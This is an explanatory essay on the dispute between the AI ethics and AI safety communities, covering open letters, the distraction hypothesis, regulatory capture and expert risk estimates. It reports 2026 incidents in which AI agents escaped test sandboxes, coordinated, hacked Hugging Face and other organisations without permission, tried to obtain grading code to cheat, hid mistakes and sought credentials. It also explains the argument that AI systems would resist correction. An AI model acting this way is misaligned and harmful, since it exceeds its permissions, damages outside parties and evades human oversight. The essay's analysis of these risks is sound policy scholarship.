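# Public understanding of AI risk and the split between AI safety and AI ethics in policy debates

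## Two research communities and their public dispute

Most people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) belong to one of two communities. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics community work mainly on the harms of AI systems that companies and governments already use, with a focus on fairness, accountability, labour and surveillance. Those in the AI safety community work mainly on keeping highly capable systems under human control and preventing catastrophe. Since 2023 the two communities have argued in open letters and the press over which dangers deserve attention first.

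An outsider could easily take "AI ethics" and "AI safety" for synonyms. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told an audience in Texas that he had done so until a few months earlier, when he learned that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) retells the story and says the line is exaggerated, though less than he would like. Häggström is a mathematician whose own work is mostly on the safety side, which may affect his view of the dispute.

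### What each community studies

AI ethics mainly studies present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people or groups. Face recognition is a standard example. A developer can truthfully report a low error rate for a system that often fails on dark-skinned faces if few of the test photographs show such faces. Suppose a test uses 900 photographs of light-skinned people and 100 of dark-skinned people, and the system gets 1 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second wrong. Its overall error rate is below 4 per cent, but 30 of its 39 mistakes involve dark-skinned people. Researchers therefore count errors separately for each group. Kahn (2020) notes in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wrote an influential paper on racial bias in such systems.

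Other work in the field covers software that screens job applicants, worker exploitation, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, the environmental harm from data centres and the power of a few technology companies, according to *The AI safety debate is confusing*, TPR's September 2026 guide to the factions.

AI safety researchers mostly study harms that AI might cause in the future. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale damage from AI because people misuse it or lose control of it. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

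The central problem in AI safety already appears in weaker systems. An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task without a person supervising each step. Its developers train it by rewarding results that score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and it may learn to pursue the score instead of what they wanted the score to measure. In 2026 OpenAI gave a group of agents a test of hacking skill, and hundreds of them broke into another company's computers. Most were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade the test, according to the outside investigators cited in NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Researchers call such agents misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those of the people who run them. The safety community fears the same fault in a system capable enough to resist correction.

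Some writers call the ethics topics near-term and the safety topics long-term. Häggström advises against these labels because many leading experts think the decisive breakthrough in AI capability may come within this decade. He also considers the boundary between the fields loose, especially in research on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

Both communities have members inside and outside the industry they criticise. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Margaret Mitchell oversaw ethical AI research there before becoming chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, whose site developers use to store and share AI code. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Safety researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research.

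Much of the money for safety research comes from effective altruism, a movement that began with global poverty but many of whose thinkers have since turned to existential risk. TPR lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among its funders. Coefficient Giving's founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's co-founder Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is its chief executive. Technology companies have employed part of the ethics community, an arrangement that broke down publicly at Google in 2020.

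### From Google to the open letters, 2020 to 2023

Gebru and several co-authors had submitted a paper on the dangers of large language models to a conference, and late that year Google asked her to withdraw it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on how to reduce the problems it raised. Gebru called the company's review opaque and irregular.

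Gebru says that Google then fired her, but Data Center Dynamics quotes Dean as saying "we accept and respect her decision to resign from Google". In Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*, she says she had set conditions for staying and promised an answer after her vacation, then learned that a senior manager had told her team she had resigned. "I hadn't resigned," she said. The managers cited an email in which she had accused Google of paying lip service to diversity. Both sides agree that the quarrel over the paper came first. Kahn reported that by 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter of solidarity with her.

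"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021. Its title compares a language model to a parrot that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Two years later, the paper appeared unexpectedly in the first footnote of an open letter about the risk of losing control of AI.

That letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), made the disagreement between the communities widely known. The institute is a nonprofit advocacy group whose major donors included Elon Musk's foundation, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They described a race to build systems that nobody,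 including their creators, could understand or reliably control. They wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, subject to outside audit. The signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. More than 2,000 people signed within days, and the count later reached 31,810.

Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors on the parrots paper replied on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, and noted that they had made the same recommendations in 2021. They objected to the letter's emphasis on imagined "powerful digital minds" and named three problems already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, a flood of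 synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. They blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, and called it a dangerous ideology. They wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected, including gig workers, artists and immigrants, to have a say.

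Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The critics' reply was a little unfair in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The signatories had asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the public with propaganda and automate away all jobs, and had demanded liability for damage that AI causes. But they treated propaganda and job loss as questions about what society should permit in future, and they did not mention the workers who filter the output of AI systems or the artists whose work companies had used. *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, describes the critics' response as among the most deeply felt that the letter drew, and dates the wider public's awareness of the tension to this exchange.

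A shorter warning followed on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It made no demand of anyone in particular. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the leading labs, signed it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, also signed. Their fellow laureate Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, was not among the more than 350 signatories (IT Brew, 2023).

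### Agent incidents and calls for a slowdown, 2026

For three years, the safety community's warnings rested largely on argument and small demonstrations. In the summer of 2026, the community could also point to incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The next day, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted Altman's statement about "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

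OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they found that the incident was worse than the company had first described. NPR reported that over several months, more than 1,000 agents had used at least one previously unknown software flaw to escape the closed environments meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. They found a way to communicate, divided up roles and left information for later agents. One agent led the attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 others joined. OpenAI had first suggested that the agents attacked to cheat on the test, but the investigators found that they already had a way to cheat, and that their motives varied and were sometimes unclear. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

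These findings are limited because OpenAI shared only some of its data and the investigators' review was, by their own account, brief. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because his team had relied so heavily on AI to read the records. OpenAI did not let outsiders examine a separate episode in which agents compromised part of the company's infrastructure.

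Anthropic reported similar trouble in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In each of the three cases, a version of its model Claude got onto the internet during a test and entered the real systems of an outside organisation without permission. The company found the cases by going through more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

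On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". A day later his announcement had more than 115 million views. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he answered the suspicion that such talk is marketing by pointing out that he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned a stake in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do.

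Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him on the main point. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, Fortune (2026) reported. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

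Four days after the resignation, on 12 September, their chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable swarm might do, even though it had hurt nobody and cost little. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
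2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

He stressed that pacing did not mean halting. He also argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

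Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", while Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. All this took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic had already made a similar appeal in June, and Altman had in July, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), which also mentions that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for government help in pacing AI.

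Critics included Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who argued against a slowdown, and the US Defense Department, which posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The AI ethics community's complaint had not changed since 2023. TPR summarised it as the view that society should deal with the harms AI is already causing. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

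### Where the two sides part

The communities disagree partly about facts, including whether AI could cause human extinction and how soon. Häggström treats this as the core issue, since there would be a strong case for spending the money and attention elsewhere if the danger were imaginary. They also disagree about whether warnings about extinction do damage by reducing attention to present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Häggström replies that concern about one kind of risk might just as well increase concern about the other, and that only evidence can settle the question.

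The two sides also disagree about motive. Company leaders signed the extinction statement and later led the calls for a slowdown, which adds to suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to this accusation against Anthropic. Bristow and colleagues observe that companies can exploit stories about uncontrollable AI for financial gain whether or not the stories are true, so evidence of a selfish motive would not show that the warning is false.

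The two communities also ask governments for different things. The safety community wants checks on the most capable systems before and during training, and lately a limit on the pace of progress. The ethics community wants disclosure, liability, and protection for workers and others affected by existing products. A legislature could adopt both programmes, though it may have to choose if public attention, money and legislative time are too scarce.

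## The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who co-wrote the parrots paper, does not think AI safety and AI ethics were ever a single community. When journalists asked her in 2023 about the "schism" between them, she objected in a post, excerpted by OODA Loop, that the word implies they were once united. In her view, one group was making noise about fantasies of all-powerful machines while the other documented harm that people were already doing in the name of AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist.

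Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person, to a group of movements. They call the group TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements expect technology to remake humanity, or give great weight to its distant future. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the same people kept appearing in several of the movements, and that listing each person's ties throughout their joint paper had become unmanageable. Gebru says her own interest was in showing how eugenic thinking influences both the wish to build AGI and ideas about what it will do.

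This history helps explain why many in the ethics community distrust the safety community, but the origin of a belief cannot show that it is false. Some people who fear extinction come from outside these movements. Hinton spent his career in mainstream computer science and, according to Fortune, changed his mind in 2023 about how far off general AI was.

The practical case against extinction warnings rests on four claims: that attention and money are limited, that talk of all-powerful machines advertises AI companies' products, that it moves blame from the companies to their software, and that it invites rules written by industry. Critics often make these claims together, though any one of them could be true while the others are false.

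### Limited attention and money

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set out the distraction hypothesis in detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, soon after the extinction statement of May 2023. Three of the four are academics in Montreal, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose between projects. They add that public attention tends to concentrate on a few issues because people take cues from one another about what to notice. They conclude that making extinction a global priority will necessarily take attention and resources from work on biased decisions, privacy, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on workers.

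Richards and his co-authors say the argument does not apply in reverse. In their view, work on bias does not take resources from work on extinction, because work on present problems would help with both. Defences against AI-assisted fraud, for example, would also protect people from a superintelligence that tried to manipulate them. Rules against a future superintelligence, however, target abilities that no system has yet, and they may get in the way of rules for today's products. Limits on the open release of AI models might help to prevent an uncontrollable system, but they could also make it harder to inspect models or break up monopolies.

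The asymmetry depends on having enough time. Richards and colleagues argue that a rogue AI would need humans until machines ran the whole economy, including mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. They also argue that it could not kill everyone with weapons of mass destruction unless governments had given it control of them. They call these steps checkpoints, at which people would see the danger coming and could intervene. Checkpoints work only if somebody is watching and able to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near running an economy, but OpenAI's first account of their actions was still incomplete.

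The essay also compares the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Risks can be compared by multiplying the size of each loss by its probability. An infinite loss would then outrank every other problem, however unlikely it was, because multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity. Richards and his co-authors are right to reject this reasoning, but the case for worrying about extinction does not depend on an infinite loss. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the probability, which Richards and his co-authors consider extremely low and Hubinger puts above 10 per cent.

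They doubted that most AI researchers really believed in the danger, since few wanted governments to control the field as tightly as nuclear research. That inference was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked for government help in pacing the technology.

Even if resources are limited, extinction warnings take resources away from present harms only if both concerns draw on the same budget and the resources would otherwise have gone to present harms. Suppose that a newspaper prints 20 articles a week about AI, 5 of them on present harms. A scare about extinction then doubles its AI coverage to 40 articles, of which 6 are on present harms. A critic could fairly complain that the share on present harms has fallen from 25 to 15 per cent, but the warnings have not reduced the coverage, since the newspaper now prints one more article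 a week on present harms than before.

Attention to extinction warnings has grown. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", his post drew roughly 1 million views in two days, according to Fortune. Coxon's announcement seven months later had passed 70 million views by the next day's broadcast of PBS NewsHour. These counts do not show what readers would have looked at instead. Finding that out would require experiments or long records of news coverage.

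The critics can point to a large funding gap. Gebru told The Markup that researchers who uncover harms are "extremely under-resourced". Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes the AI analyst Gary Marcus, who puts the funding of those who warn of doom at close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. But a donor who funds safety research out of a belief in longtermism might never have funded a study of hiring software. It is easier to imagine safety research taking money from work on present harms inside a government agency that has one research budget to divide.

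Gebru repeated the complaint about attention in a CNN interview around the start of December 2026. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she said talk of future autonomous machines and of geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and concentrated power. If she is right about rivalry, it will be hard to tell how much of the neglect is due to extinction warnings, because competition with China has been taking up attention at the same time.

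The journalist Kelsey Piper has replied that the harms critics call neglected have changed over time. The critics' lists partly support this. In 2023 Richards and colleagues called AI's carbon emissions minuscule compared with those of computing as a whole. By May 2026 Bender was accusing companies of drawing attention away from "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. But Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had already included the exploitation of workers in the list they published in March 2023. Critics may also have good reason to change their lists as the industry changes, since data centres are now a bigger burden than they were.

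Data centres pose a more direct problem for the distraction hypothesis, because they became a major political issue while extinction warnings were at their loudest. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna acknowledge this on their own podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The description of the episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) notes that voters in the US elections of November 2026 widely rejected the build-out of data centres. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, even traces much of the backlash against data centres to the industry's two years of frightening predictions. He offers no data for this, and opposition might have been stronger still without the talk of extinction. But the example shows that a present harm can win attention while extinction warnings are prominent.

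Alex Turner is another kind of counterexample. He worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind and considers extinction the greater risk, yet he says he resigned over autonomous weapons. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) dates the news to July and describes a contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recalls that he began campaigning in January, after Department of Homeland Security officers had killed at least two people. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the relevant parts of the department.

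He moved on to military AI when the Pentagon pressured Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions. On his Substack, turntrout, he describes a petition that more than 250 colleagues signed and 25 pages of alternative contract language that he wrote for Google. He sent his proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two policy staff, but it went no further before Google signed.

Turner complains that "AI ethics leaders" did nothing. His main example is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose members almost unanimously supported a statement backing Anthropic, but the promised vote never took place. As its name suggests, the association is not purely an ethics body, so the episode is weak evidence about the ethics community as the term is usually used in this dispute. One researcher's conduct also cannot show how a public or a parliament divides its attention, but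 it does show that a person can rank extinction first and still spend months on a present harm, and lose his job as a result.

Some critics have a moral objection that would hold even if attention were unlimited. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who lists low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people among those whom AI systems already threaten. She says that if society acts only once a threat also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world", it treats the harm to everyone else as unimportant until then. Her objection applies to people who cite extinction as the reason to regulate AI at all, and has much less force against those who wanted regulation anyway.

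### Warnings as advertising

Gebru also regards talk of superintelligence as a sales pitch. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable the systems are. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes Bender as saying that when companies talk about AI, they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

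Gebru argued on a podcast in November that saying a product could kill the customer works as advertising because the warning carries a "coded message". *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) records her version of that message: if we, the good guys, control this machine god, it will bring utopia, but if anyone else controls it, it will bring an apocalypse. A frightened government then has a reason to give contracts to the companies that sound most responsible, and investors have a reason to believe that the product is powerful.

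She connected the rhetoric with the defence contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic want and with their plans to sell shares to the public. She then added that the companies were now using the rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. A weakness of this explanation is that it is hard to refute, since it covers both the sale and its postponement. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money so fast that they may want a slowdown for financial reasons. That is easier to check, because company accounts could support or undermine it.

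The advertising claim can be about motive or effect. If it is about motive, company leaders must be knowingly exaggerating the danger, or at least repeating it because doing so is profitable. Some evidence points the other way. Gebru herself recalls asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was not the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every single human but AI could. He had no chatbot to sell until years later. PBS NewsHour quoted Coxon as saying "This is not a marketing stunt", and Marks, the Anthropic safety lead who backed him, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A cynic would reply that senior staff also own the most shares, but that objection does not apply to Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely and who puts the odds of catastrophe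 at 10 to 20 per cent.

If the argument is about the effect of the warnings, the speaker's sincerity does not matter. Kinzinger thinks that when Altman predicts the end of much human work, investors hear that they must not stay out, whatever Altman believes. Gebru applied the same reasoning to Senator Bernie Sanders, who has no AI product. According to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026), she criticised him in May 2026 for adopting "doomer" views and argued that calling AI godlike or demonic helps the firms that sell it. For this to hold, the warnings would have to attract more investment and custom than they drive away. Nobody seems to have measured that, and if Kinzinger is right about the data centres, the industry's predictions have led to local opposition.

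The critics also assume that claims about AI's power are false. Bender called those claims "unsubstantiated" in May 2026, but that position became harder to defend over the summer. By September, an OpenAI model had solved a centuries-old mathematical problem in hours, according to a *WIRED* passage quoted by Science and Culture. Mathematical brilliance does not make a system dangerous, and the same model may still be unreliable at other work. But weak products are no longer much evidence that the warnings are hype, so critics who call them hype now have to argue about the danger itself.

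Bender also criticises the press's choice of whom to treat as an expert. Prospect quotes her lament over "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists readily believe industry insiders and put critics in a "sceptics box". The magazine gives the example of a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Bender wants many kinds of expertise in the discussion to counter the growing power of technology companies.

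She has a good case. Engineers may know what a model can do in a test, but that gives them no special insight into labour markets or government. Hubinger offered his figure as a personal view, and a reporter could have asked how he reached it. The critics should face the same scrutiny. A linguist or a sociologist has no special authority on whether future systems will resist control, so both sides have to give reasons for their views on that question.

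### Blame and liability

In September 2026, 27 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They used "misalignment", a word safety researchers apply to machines, to criticize AI companies for rushing out results on famous open problems to show off their products. In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, Ringer (2026) takes the declaration as a model for how to talk about AI in general. Ringer argues that if people imagine a tool might destroy humanity of its own volition, companies can "launder responsibility" to it. But companies decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it.

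Ringer applies this to the Hugging Face attack. In one July headline, OpenAI's model "went rogue". It would have been just as accurate to write that OpenAI ran a test and failed to contain it, which also identifies who could have acted differently. Gebru had earlier made much the same point to The Markup about the word "intelligent". In her view, humanlike language about the models lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems.

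Whether the language shifts blame depends on how the public, regulators and courts respond, and the response to the attack so far does not fit the claim well. Science and Culture notes that Senator Richard Blumenthal sent his questions about OpenAI's security lapses to Altman. Coxon, who talked about extinction more vividly than almost anyone, blamed two companies by name. Public warnings could even weaken a company's legal position, because an executive who has said for years that the product might kill people will find it hard to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

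Responsibility would actually shift away from companies if they gained legal immunity in exchange for following safety rules. Gebru says that they are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that existing laws will not hold them liable. The conservative site Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) also accuses them of wanting a liability shield, but cites no bill. A law on safety testing would do what Gebru fears if companies could avoid lawsuits by complying, but it would add to their duties if it required testing and injured people could still sue.

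### Rules written by industry

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, accept that companies have a legitimate role in making policy, so an executive's presence at a hearing does not prove regulatory capture. Capture requires the rules, or the way officials apply them, to favour the industry at the public's expense.

Kinzinger is suspicious that Amodei and his fiercest rivals agreed on the need for new rules so soon after Coxon's posts in September 2026. He calls it "a convenient sequence of events", though he does not claim that anyone staged it. At the end of the month, President Trump and leading executives signed voluntary safety standards. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Goodman (2026) reports on the White House announcement and on Gebru's verdict that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture".

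Townhall, making the charge from the right, claims that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take nearly 90 per cent of AI revenue, and that each new rule adds a fixed cost that giants can absorb but start-ups cannot. If a compulsory audit cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the audit, while one with revenue of $10 million would spend half. This argument holds only if the rule covers small companies. A law that applied only to the most expensive and capable systems would leave most start-ups alone, though it might still discourage them from trying to catch up.

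Gebru and Townhall both accuse the companies of capture, but Gebru says the companies want weak rules they can police themselves, while Townhall says they want strict rules that will crush competitors. The White House standards fit Gebru's account better, because a voluntary standard does not burden a rival that ignores it. Amodei's proposals for common limits and legislation fit Townhall's better. The standards also did not require a shared fear of extinction, since Huang, who had argued against a slowdown, stood with Amodei at the announcement.

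Townhall also points out that the companies could slow down whenever they liked. They could do so together, but any company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind, and the companies give this as their reason for wanting common rules. A company that wanted to hold back its competitors would give the same reason. The details of the proposed rules are more informative, such as who chooses the auditors, whether the limits bind the companies that proposed them, and whether anyone outside the industry can enforce them.

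Critics in the ethics community mostly want governments to use powers they already have. Wimbish and Dayen ask why Congress should panic when it "could just use existing laws". The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the industry's concentration of power, rejects "passive alarm" and proposes worker organising and a "zero-trust" policy agenda. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London quoted in Prospect, fears that regulation aimed at a "future fantasy" would mean giving up "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

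Existing law works well for many present harms. An applicant rejected by a biased program can sue for discrimination, and a court can order compensation. But lawsuits come after the damage, so existing law is poorly suited to extinction. How far governments should go beyond existing law therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which cannot be judged from the motives behind extinction warnings or the attention they receive.

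## The argument for treating catastrophic risk as a policy priority

The safety community begins its case by explaining how misuse or loss of control could lead to a catastrophe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe both routes in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* before they assess the sceptics' objections. Most of the seven authors are academic philosophers, but Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

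As evidence that AI could be misused, proponents cite an experiment in which researchers used software for designing medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. A language model could similarly give step-by-step help to someone who wants to make a dangerous virus but lacks the training.

The argument about loss of control begins with developers' difficulty in specifying exactly what they want, a problem King Midas had when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. An AI system will probably have reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged, because these help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The system may therefore resist when developers try to correct a fault, and it may succeed if it has improved its own abilities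 far beyond theirs.

This kind of disaster requires every step. A system with the wrong goal would do limited damage if it stayed weak, and people could fix a powerful one if it didn't prevent them from doing so.

### Evidence from agents that acted without permission

The attack on Hugging Face gave the safety community its best evidence so far for the middle steps of the argument. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The attacks fit the theory, since access to more computers helps with almost any goal. The self-sacrifice fits less well, because the theory predicts that a system will protect itself, although one could treat the whole swarm as the system. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally flawed but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and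 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a disaster would still fall far short of extinction.

Other tests have gone wrong in similar ways. Google acknowledged that its Gemini agents got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases, including systems that hid their mistakes and sought login credentials without authorisation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

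Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that, in the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, the company had deliberately run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and that errors in setting up the test environments contributed. A sceptic could conclude that careless people caused the break-ins, and that ordinary good practice would prevent worse incidents.

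Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They accept that correcting familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks, but doubt that anyone can tell which failings matter most without studying the extreme cases. Carelessness is also hard to eliminate in an industry that moves so fast. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic found it was struggling to check new test environments as fast as it created them.

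Hinton compared the Hugging Face attack to the partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. He expects an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl by the end of 2027, perhaps a massive power failure or a week in which the financial system stops working. Unlike most predictions in this debate, this one could soon be proved wrong. He thinks humanity could recover from such a disaster and might then take AI risk seriously.

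### What the experts estimate

Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent applies to future systems, as Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* notes. He considers the risk from existing models low, but wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

When Hinton backed that figure on the BBC, he added that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk sensibly, and that it would be just as rash to put it at 1 per cent. His estimate of the timing has shortened from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps 10 or fewer, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). He told NDTV that his own figure of 10 to 20 per cent for catastrophic harm was a "gut feeling".

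Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it was unacceptable to deploy models that could evade human control, "and that is on the horizon". He has also called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects percentage estimates of the risk and argued in a 2025 book with Nate Soares that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

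Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

In November Amodei argued that the danger from a model depends on how carefully developers train and test it, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the picture of developers rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" and thinks they can make the risk very small with the right choices. The safety blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and considers even the standards Anthropic aspires to "woefully inadequate".

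These statements do not establish a consensus figure. Some are about extinction within ten years, and others are about catastrophe or loss of control. They also come from people who have devoted themselves to the danger, who are not a random sample of experts.

### Expected losses

Suppose a government can spend the same money on either of two programmes. A health programme would certainly save 10,000 lives. An AI testing programme would cut the risk of extinction by one hundredth of its current level. If the risk is 10 per cent, testing lowers it to 9.9 per cent. In a population of 8 billion, that reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves 8 million lives on average. The table repeats the calculation for smaller risks and for testing that is a hundred times less effective.

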